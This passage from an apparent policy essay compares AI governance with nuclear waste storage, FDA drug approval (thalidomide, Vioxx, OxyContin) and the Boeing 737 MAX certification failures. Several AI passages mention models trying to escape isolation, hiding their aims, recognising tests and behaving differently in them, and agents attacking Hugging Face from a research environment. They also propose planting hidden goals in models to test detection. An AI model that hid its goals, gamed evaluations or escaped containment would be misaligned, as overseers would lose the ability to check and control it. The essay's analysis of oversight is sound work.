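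The developer could instead run the model in an isolated environment to study it. This would help alignment research, but the isolation has to hold even if the model tries to escape. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Even a long record of containing weaker models would be limited evidence that a stronger one could be contained, for much the same reason the court gave about the leaking pools.

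A third option is to keep selling weaker models and hold back the stronger ones until alignment research catches up. This is probably the nearest equivalent to dry storage, because the business can continue. But the developer has to know which models are dangerous, which is harder than knowing that spent fuel is radioactive, because a misaligned model may hide its aims. The option also works only if competitors hold back their stronger models.

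AI may therefore have a safe interim state, but only if a developer stops before it builds or deploys a system it cannot control. The NRC's estimate of when a permanent solution would be ready could be off by decades without much danger, because the spent fuel was already stored fairly safely. A developer that continues while trusting that alignment will be solved in time does not have that margin for error.

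### What makes such a promise checkable

The promises about nuclear waste differed in how anyone could tell that they had failed, and in who paid for delay:

| Promise | Sign of failure | Result of delay |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, 1984: a repository by 2007 to 2009 | None open by the end of 2009 | The NRC set a later date |
| Congress, 1982: the government collects fuel from 1998 | No collection in 1998 | Taxpayers compensate utilities |
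| NRC, 2010: a repository "when necessary" | No clear sign | None specified |
| California, 1976: no new reactor before approved disposal | A new reactor without it | Companies cannot build |

A date lets outsiders see a failure, but it was not enough here. The NRC set a date in 1984, replaced it in 1990, some 17 years before it fell due, and went on licensing. The contracts with the Department of Energy had a date and a penalty, but taxpayers paid the penalty, and they could do little to speed up the work. California's law had no date, but it was effective because the consequence applied automatically and fell on the companies that wanted to proceed.

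A developer that says only that alignment will be ready by the time it matters is making the kind of promise the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission made in 2010, when it said a waste repository would be available "when necessary." A conditional commitment, such as DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs if evidence showed that they caused harm by damaging the ozone layer, is better if someone other than the company decides whether the condition has been met.

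To make a checkable promise about alignment, a developer might agree to a test in which outside researchers secretly train hidden goals into 20 of 40 models. By a fixed date, the developer must identify at least 18 of the 20 while wrongly flagging no more than two of the others. Until it passes, it may not train a model above a stated level of capability. The outside researchers announce the result. Planted goals may be easier to detect than goals that arise by accident, so passing would not prove that the developer could find the accidental kind. But everyone would know if it failed, and the delay would fall on the developer.

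## Drug makers: evidence before sale

Before an American drug company can sell a new medicine, it must produce evidence that the medicine is safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must accept that evidence. This is the opposite of the rule that kept lead in gasoline for half a century. Congress adopted the drug requirement in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a drug disaster.

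### A poison that was legal to sell

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous, although medical journals had reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the mixture killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

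Massengill had broken no safety law, because none required it to test the drug. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it. Inspectors and local officials tracked down all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. The firm's owner regretted the deaths but said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part."

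The following year Congress required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, as the FDA's *Part II* describes. But if the FDA did not act within 60 days, the company could start selling anyway.

### The application Frances Kelsey would not approve

In 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already sold in dozens of countries, where many doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she could reject it only by proving that the drug was unsafe, and she had no data to do so. But Merrell had not given her convincing evidence of safety either. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* reports that she kept insisting on reliable evidence despite constant pressure from the company.

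About a year later, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or severely shortened limbs. The drug affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey had not foreseen this, but she could hold the drug back without knowing what was wrong with it because the company had not shown that it was safe.

The law did much less to control drugs still being tested. While Kelsey was reviewing the application, Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets, without the FDA's knowledge, to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that at least 207 of the patients were pregnant and 17 had babies with deformities.

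Congress closed both gaps in 1962. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* lists the main changes, which also included inspections of factories and control over advertisements for prescription drugs:

| | Before 1938 | From 1938 | From 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before sale | Not required | Required | Required |
| Proof that the drug works | Not required | Not required | Required, from controlled studies |
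| If the FDA does nothing | Company may sell | Company may sell after 60 days | Company may not sell |
| Tests on patients | Unregulated | Barely regulated | Company must send the FDA its plans and get patients' consent |

### From the laboratory to the label

A company begins by testing a compound on cells and animals to look for poisonous effects and find a dose that people might tolerate. It then sends the FDA a plan for human trials. The first trials usually involve a few dozen healthy volunteers and look mainly for side effects. The next trials involve up to a few hundred patients and test whether the drug seems to work, and at what dose. The last and largest trials, often with 1,000 to 3,000 patients, compare the drug with an existing treatment or with a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient.

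The patients who do not get the new drug are the control group. A computer assigns people to the groups at random, so that each group has, for example, roughly the same number of smokers. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking what, so their hopes cannot affect the results. If one group has so many more heart attacks than the other that chance cannot easily explain the gap, the difference in treatment must be the cause.

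The company sends all its results to the FDA. Under the effectiveness standard that Congress set in 1962, quoted in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*, qualified experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from well-controlled studies that the drug does what its label claims. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lets the FDA refuse approval without finding anything wrong with the drug itself, either because there is too little information to judge its safety or because the proposed label is misleading. The burden of proof stays with the company after sales begin, because under the U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as later amended, the FDA can withdraw a drug if new evidence means that it is "not shown to be safe".

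The label is part of the approval and lists the drug's approved uses, dose, and risks. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not promote those uses.

Even a trial of 3,000 patients will probably miss a fatal side effect that affects 1 in 10,000, so companies also have to report serious side effects after sales begin. These reports are best at revealing a drug's harm when the injury is unusual. Thalidomide's victims had deformities so rare that doctors in two countries noticed them independently. But heart attacks are common among 65-year-olds, so a doctor whose patient has one at that age has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

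### Vioxx: a result with two explanations

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Older drugs of the same general type relieve arthritis pain but can cause stomach ulcers and dangerous bleeding, and Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to try to show that Vioxx was gentler. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reported the results in November 2000. Doctors at 301 centers in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took Vioxx, at twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and half took naproxen, an older painkiller. The researchers followed them for a median of nine months.

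VIGOR was designed to compare the stomach safety of Vioxx and naproxen. For every 100 patients treated for a year, 2.1 had serious stomach trouble on Vioxx and 4.5 on naproxen. But 0.4 percent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen patients. Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a lower risk with naproxen. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, objects that they had expressed the stomach results as the risk of Vioxx relative to naproxen, and that the switch obscured a nearly fivefold difference in heart attacks.

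Merck's explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. This was a reasonable idea, because aspirin prevents heart attacks by making blood less likely to clot, and naproxen has a similar effect. VIGOR could not test it, because people with rheumatoid arthritis need treatment and so no group took a placebo. The final count was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, and a placebo group of the same size would have shown which explanation was right:

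| If the truth was that | Vioxx | Naproxen | Placebo would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naproxen protects the heart | 20 | 4 | About 20 |
| Vioxx harms the heart | 20 | 4 | About 4 |

Merck's explanation that Vioxx was harmless also required naproxen to have prevented about four heart attacks in five, whereas aspirin prevents fewer than half. An FDA reviewer pointed out in February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial supported this explanation. That September the FDA sent Merck a warning letter about its promotion of Vioxx, saying that the situation was "not at all clear", according to California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads*.

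The FDA still took until April 2002 to get the heart-attack result onto the label, 22 months after Merck submitted it. The agency had to negotiate new warnings with the manufacturer until Congress let it order them in 2007. Meanwhile, Merck kept advertising. At a Senate Finance Committee hearing, *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), Senator Charles Grassley put sales in 2003 at $2.5 billion and direct-to-consumer advertising at $160 million.

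The VIGOR paper, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, also gave readers incomplete figures. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by editors of the journal, revealed that the paper had left out three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. The editors had seen an internal memorandum showing that at least two of the paper's authors knew of these heart attacks more than four months before publication. Merck answered that they had occurred after the cut-off date for the analysis. The FDA had the full count and made it public in 2001, which is a good argument for giving a regulator the data instead of the company's article about them.

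A different trial settled the matter. Merck was testing whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps, and since the participants did not need a painkiller, the control group could take a placebo. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other problems linked to blood clots, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Adjusted for time in the trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high on Vioxx. The gap appeared only after 18 months, so a one-year trial at this dose might well have missed it. The researchers stopped the trial on September 30, 2004, on the advice of its outside safety board, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide the same day.

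About 20 million Americans had reportedly taken Vioxx. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told senators that his study implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Using the risks found in Merck's own trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000. The higher figures assume that ordinary users faced the same added risk as the trial patients, which nobody has measured directly.

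In 2007 Merck paid $4.85 billion to settle about 50,000 lawsuits over Vioxx, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Merck will pay $950M to settle Vioxx investigation*. In 2011 it agreed to pay the government another $950 million and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The 2011 civil settlement covered the allegation that Merck had misled doctors about the heart risk, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*, so no court ruled on it there. JURIST's *DOJ and Merck reach settlement agreement in Vioxx suit* (2011) reports that Merck admitted no liability in the civil settlement and said it had "acted responsibly and in good faith".

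Berman argues from internal emails that Merck's scientists knew of the danger while the company was promoting Vioxx. But Merck paid for the placebo-controlled trial that led it to withdraw the drug, and it would have had good reason to avoid that trial if it had been sure the drug was dangerous. Some people at the company may have persuaded themselves that naproxen explained the apparent danger, since the theory was plausible and billions of dollars depended on it.

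### One sentence on OxyContin's label

Vioxx's makers had at least run trials that could expose its danger. With OxyContin, the FDA approved a safety claim that nobody had tested.

OxyContin is a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone, made by Purdue Pharma. The FDA approved it in December 1995 with a label stating that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The reasoning was that people who abuse opioids want a sudden rush, which a slow-release tablet would not give, and that Purdue's earlier slow-release morphine tablet had not been widely abused. Purdue had not clinically studied whether people were less likely to abuse OxyContin.

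The reasoning held only if people swallowed the tablets whole. Crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once, as another part of the same label warned patients. Slow absorption had been measured in intact tablets, but the claim that it would reduce abuse was a guess about how people would behave. The FDA's later tobacco rules treat those two kinds of claim separately.

The sentence let Purdue's sales representatives tell doctors that the government had approved the claim. Sales grew from $48 million in 1996 to about $1.1 billion in 2000. In 2001, after widespread reports of abuse and overdose, the FDA had the sentence removed and added its strongest type of warning. By then, the officer who had overseen the original review had gone to work for Purdue. This does not prove that he had favored the company, but it damaged confidence in the review.

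In 2007 Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to a felony. It admitted that some supervisors and employees had, with intent to defraud or mislead, promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors, and they and the company paid about $634 million in total. The misconduct continued after these penalties, and in 2020 Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three more felonies, including conspiracies to defraud the United States and to pay illegal kickbacks.

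By then thousands of lawsuits had bankrupted Purdue. Its owners, members of the Sackler family, have denied wrongdoing. They offered billions of dollars for a settlement that would have protected them from further suits, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that a bankruptcy court could not impose that protection on people who had not agreed to it. In November 2025 a judge approved a new plan worth about $7.4 billion, most of which the Sacklers will pay over 15 years. The plan ends their ownership of Purdue, and people who reject the settlement can still sue the family.

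### The cost of waiting

Strict approval can also kill people by delaying drugs that would have saved them. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it for two more years of testing leads to 20,000 deaths. The FDA has a reason to be too cautious, because those victims are hard to identify, whereas an official who approves a harmful drug may have to explain it to a Senate committee.

Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 amendments and 15.7 a year in the following decade. Opponents of the amendments said that the extra tests raised prices and that patients should be free to choose a safe drug even if nobody had proved it worked.

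Some of the missing drugs probably would not have worked. Congress had told the FDA to review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and the agency found roughly 1,050 of about 3,400 products ineffective. But if three in ten of the earlier new drugs were ineffective, about 32 effective ones a year would remain, still twice the later total. So the loss of ineffective drugs can explain only part of the drop. It is uncertain how much of the rest the law caused, because drug research changed in other ways during the same years.

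Careful testing does not have to be slow. In 2020, companies tested Covid vaccines in randomized trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, and the FDA authorized the first ones within a year of the virus's discovery. Governments had paid for factories in advance, and the companies overlapped steps normally done in sequence. Approval can also come with conditions. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide to treat a complication of leprosy, but required doctors and patients to register, and women to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception.

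### Whether an AI model can be tested like a drug

Drug approval works partly because a tablet sold next year contains the same compound as the tablets in the trial. A developer could keep an AI model unchanged too, but developers replace their models every few months, and customers connect them to new tools that change what the models can do. The VIGOR trial took nearly two years from its first patient to publication. Results from a trial that slow would often arrive after the developer had stopped selling the model. Delay would also cost more than it does for most drugs, because each month of testing would take up a large part of the model's commercial life.

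A drug also has a stated use, so the FDA knows what benefit to weigh against the risk. Because the Vioxx label listed the approved uses, Merck could commit a crime by promoting the drug for a kind of arthritis that wasn't listed. A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses. Regulators could approve a model for particular jobs, such as reading X-rays, much as they approve drugs. But nobody would apply for permission to use a model for making weapons, so the most dangerous uses would never appear on the label.

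Control groups are harder to use for some AI risks than for others. Researchers can give AI help to half of a group of students and compare their learning with the other half's, but they cannot run such a comparison for a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

Researchers can still use a trial to find out whether AI helps people do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public example. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and had eight weeks to learn skills like those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to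 a group that could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen such requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Experts' forecast for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |

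AI made no significant difference to completing the core tasks, and experts had greatly overestimated how well both groups would do. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The same models had scored very well on written biology tests, so those tests alone would have given a misleading picture of what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

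AI may still have helped. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40 percent, though no benefit was also plausible. A company that cited this trial as proof of safety would be making the "no harm has been shown" mistake.

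Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. A real project would have been harder in some ways, because the participants did the tasks separately and did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. But experienced biologists might get far more out of the same models, because they would notice wrong answers and ask better questions. The models dated from the summer of 2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time the results appeared the following February. Unlike a finding about one drug, which normally stays valid, a finding about "AI" starts to go out of date with the next release.

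The trial was also not designed to detect misalignment. It measured what people achieved when they asked a model for help, so it could not show what a model might do on its own initiative. Adding participants would not solve the problem of models that recognize tests and behave differently in them. Drug trials never face this problem, because a pill works the same way inside and outside a trial.

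Several practices from drug regulation would still improve AI testing. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success before the work began, which made it hard to pick a flattering one later. They also disclosed that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, had helped pay for the study and had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication. The Forum had no authority over the design, but regulators could require funding from someone with no stake in the result. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports keep information reliable in clinical trials and aviation, and that AI evaluation has yet to match these practices.

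The 1962 rules on experimental drugs may be the part of the system most relevant to AI. Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but it still reached 20,000 patients because the law hardly covered drugs still being tested. An approval rule that applied only when a developer put a model on sale would have the same gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a research environment, before such a rule would have required a permit. To cover that risk, a regulator would need to see the developer's plans before the dangerous experiments began, as the FDA now does before a company first tests a new drug on people.

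## Boeing's 737 MAX: a maker that helped certify its own aircraft

The American aviation regulator lets a manufacturer's own employees make many of the decisions needed to approve its aircraft. In the drug industry, government scientists decide whether a company's results are good enough. Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the government's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

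### Who checks a new airliner

Before a manufacturer can sell an airliner in the United States, it needs a type certificate, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) finding that the design meets federal safety standards. A new version of an old design needs only an amended certificate, and the FAA may excuse it from some newer rules. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth variation on that design. Boeing's other airliners all have a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first, but Boeing persuaded the FAA that giving the MAX one would be impractical and too expensive.

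Delegated certification lets a manufacturer's own staff check compliance on the regulator's behalf. The FAA has used it for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries use it too. Regulators delegate because airliners have become too complex for a small public agency to check every part, and the engineers who know a flight computer best usually work for the company that designed it. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. The FAA was supposed to concentrate on whatever was new or critical to safety.

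*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, shows how the FAA's share of the certification work shrank. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. At first it kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered the aircraft's new flight-control software. In December 2016 it let Boeing approve one of them. The next month it rejected a draft of the other because of errors, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft two months later.

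The Boeing employees who did this work were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of those who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure".

### One sensor and a four-second pilot

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing. When the nose was already high, the engines tended to push it higher, and the controls felt lighter than the rules allowed. Boeing fixed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface on the tail. MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessors, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

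MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had already built a more cautious version for a military refueling tanker:

| | Air Force tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that MCAS used | At least two | One |
| How often it could push the nose down | Once per activation | Repeatedly |
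| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the controls | Use two cutoff switches |

In the first design for the MAX, MCAS could act only if the angle-of-attack sensor showed a high angle and the aircraft was maneuvering hard, so a broken sensor could not trigger it alone. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test flights showed poor handling near a stall, Boeing let MCAS act at low speed without a hard maneuver and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. If the pilot corrected the movement and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS could repeat it five seconds later. Boeing did not redo its failure analysis for the new design.

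Boeing expected pilots to recognize an unwanted MCAS activation and respond within about four seconds, as FAA guidance also assumed, so it rated the activation as less than catastrophic. Federal rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe, so Boeing's choice to use only one sensor depended on that rating.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, alongside a note that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the result. The committee found no sign that anyone told the agency, and Boeing said no rule required it to. One slow response does not show that most pilots would be slow, but Boeing was relying on pilots as its backup and needed to know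 how often they would fail. It had not tested how they would cope with the other alarms that a broken sensor sets off.

Boeing's engineers asked the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015 one of the FAA's representatives at the company asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told investigators he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Nobody with authority over the design had connected these facts. Unlike the tobacco memoranda, these exchanges look mostly like sincere error.

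### A million dollars per aircraft

Boeing was less innocent about pilot training. Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions, and Boeing had promised this. In 2011 it agreed to charge Southwest Airlines at least $1 million less for each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

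At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan. On March 30, 2016, hours after two senior managers approved a redesign that made MCAS stronger, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

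That August the FAA provisionally accepted training on a computer, which it expected to take about two hours. The following year Forkner wrote to a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training.

Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS, by name and as a new system, to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS's existence from the FAA. But FAA officials lacked an accurate picture of what the system could do. They wrote 88 formal papers on particular MAX certification issues, none of them about MCAS.

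### Two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Bali with a newly installed angle sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the two pilots struggled until a third pilot riding along told them to use the cutoff switches. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported some of the warnings but not the use of the switches. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

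On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX soon after it left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. By then pilots had instructions to cut power to the stabilizer motor with the cutoff switches, and this crew did so. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

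Pilots could hardly be a dependable backup for a system that Boeing had left out of their manual. Some commentators nevertheless blamed the airlines. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and investigators found that its mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair showed a different aircraft. Better maintenance or a quicker crew might well have prevented the first crash.

The MAX also had a cockpit message meant to warn pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but it did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing blamed its software supplier, but the committee found that Boeing had tested and approved the software in 2015.

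### The estimate of 15 more crashes

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false readings from the angle sensor. On November 7, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how to respond when the stabilizer pushed the nose down. Neither document mentioned MCAS, although the FAA had named it in a draft before deleting the reference.

On December 3 the FAA finished calculating the remaining risk. It estimated that if MCAS was not fixed, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years and that 99 of 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

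The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019, and it relied on the directive to protect passengers until then. The estimate seemed to support that decision. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft in 30 years is one crash per 9,600 years of aircraft service. Fewer than 400 MAXs were flying, so the chance of another crash before July was, by this rough calculation, about 2 percent. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the agency, defended the decision to Congress by saying that officials had thought the directive sufficient, Aerospace America reports. Boeing said the FAA had agreed that the interim measures "sufficed to allow continued operation", according to TravelPulse's *Document Shows FAA Predicted More Fatal Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*.

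The weak point was the assumption that 99 of 100 crews could cope with the fault. If 10 in 100 failed instead of one, the same method would give 150 crashes and a 20 percent chance of a crash before July. The FAA already knew of two crews that had faced the fault. One had crashed, and the other had needed a third pilot. Those outcomes would be unlikely if the assumption were right, although other crews might have handled the fault without anyone reporting it.

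Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes. After the second, China, Britain, Australia and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days, while the FAA said it saw no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, after satellite data and a part from the wreckage showed how similar the two flights had been. In 2022 a National Academies of Sciences panel proposed 13 improvements to the FAA's method of estimating risk. The agency declined to discuss its 2018 risk estimate for the MAX with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

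### A compliant aircraft

The FAA also asked experts from NASA and foreign aviation authorities to review the certification with its own staff. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), made 12 recommendations. They found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to one another. The experts thought that if the agency's engineers had understood the whole system, they would probably have demanded a separate study, which would probably have exposed the danger. Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* quotes their finding of "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the project.

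The congressional investigators blamed both Boeing and the FAA, and said the agency failed to oversee the company because of regulatory capture. They also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor, including one about the MAX's rudder cables and another about lightning protection on the larger 787.

Boeing reviewed its work after the first crash and concluded that it had broken no rules. The FAA reached the same conclusion in a draft review in February 2019. They may have been right. That would be worse than if Boeing had cheated, because an honest company could follow the same rules and produce the same aircraft. In October 2019, Boeing's chief engineer for airliners accepted that pilots wanted more information and said the company would add it to their manuals.

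A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue. Even the harshest critics mostly wanted to fix delegation rather than end it, since replacing thousands of Boeing engineers with civil servants would take many years.

### The penalties and the new law

In November 2018 Boeing issued a press release that picked out evidence of pilot error and poor maintenance and called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". An internal review had already found that MCAS was an "airplane safety issue", and the company was redesigning it. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that no surprise or gap had slipped through certification, although he knew of information that cast doubt on this. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) found that Boeing and Muilenburg had negligently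 misled investors. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Boeing's penalty was about what it would have owed Southwest on the firm orders alone if the FAA had required simulator training.

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement (Cooley PubCo, *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges*, 2022). Most of the money went to airlines. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the settlement's terms. Forkner, one of the two pilots, was the only person to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

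In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department was due to end, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Workers had not put back the bolts that held it. The department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for Boeing paying or investing $1.1 billion. The judge dismissed the case that November, saying he did not agree that dismissal served the public interest but had no power to prevent it.

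Congress changed the certification law in December 2020 to require manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can act on the flight controls without the pilot's command. The FAA must now examine a company's assumptions about pilots before delegating approval of a critical system. Managers face fines if they pressure employees who represent the FAA.

The law still allowed the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers. The FAA returned the MAX to service in November 2020 after a 20-month review of the flight-control system, but it stopped letting Boeing issue the final certificate for each new MAX. In February 2024 an expert panel that the law had created found that Boeing's staff still had reason to fear retaliation for raising safety concerns. In 2025 the FAA extended Boeing's authority to approve designs on its behalf by three years. That September it began letting Boeing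 certify finished aircraft again, in alternate weeks, so that FAA inspectors could compare their findings with Boeing's.

### The record before and since

American airlines operated about 90 million passenger flights in the decade before the MAX was grounded, and one passenger died in an accident. The death rate had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. A collision between an army helicopter and an airliner over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but it was the first major American airline disaster since 2009.

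Several things produced this record. Jet engines became far more reliable, and new instruments warned pilots of mountains and other aircraft. Pilots trained for emergencies in simulators, which makes Boeing's campaign against simulator training look worse. Crash investigators work for an agency that neither regulates nor promotes airlines, and they publish what they find. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence. In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed a joint team that studies data from ordinary flights to find hazards before anyone is hurt. Simpson and colleagues consider such industry groups key to the improvement.

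Defenders of delegation can fairly point out that it was in place throughout those years. But most of the aircraft flying then had been designed before the FAA expanded the manufacturers' role after 2005, so the record offers little evidence of how well the expanded system handles a new design. Two early tests of that system were the 787, which the FAA grounded in 2013 after battery fires, and the MAX.

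### Why airlines do not advertise safety

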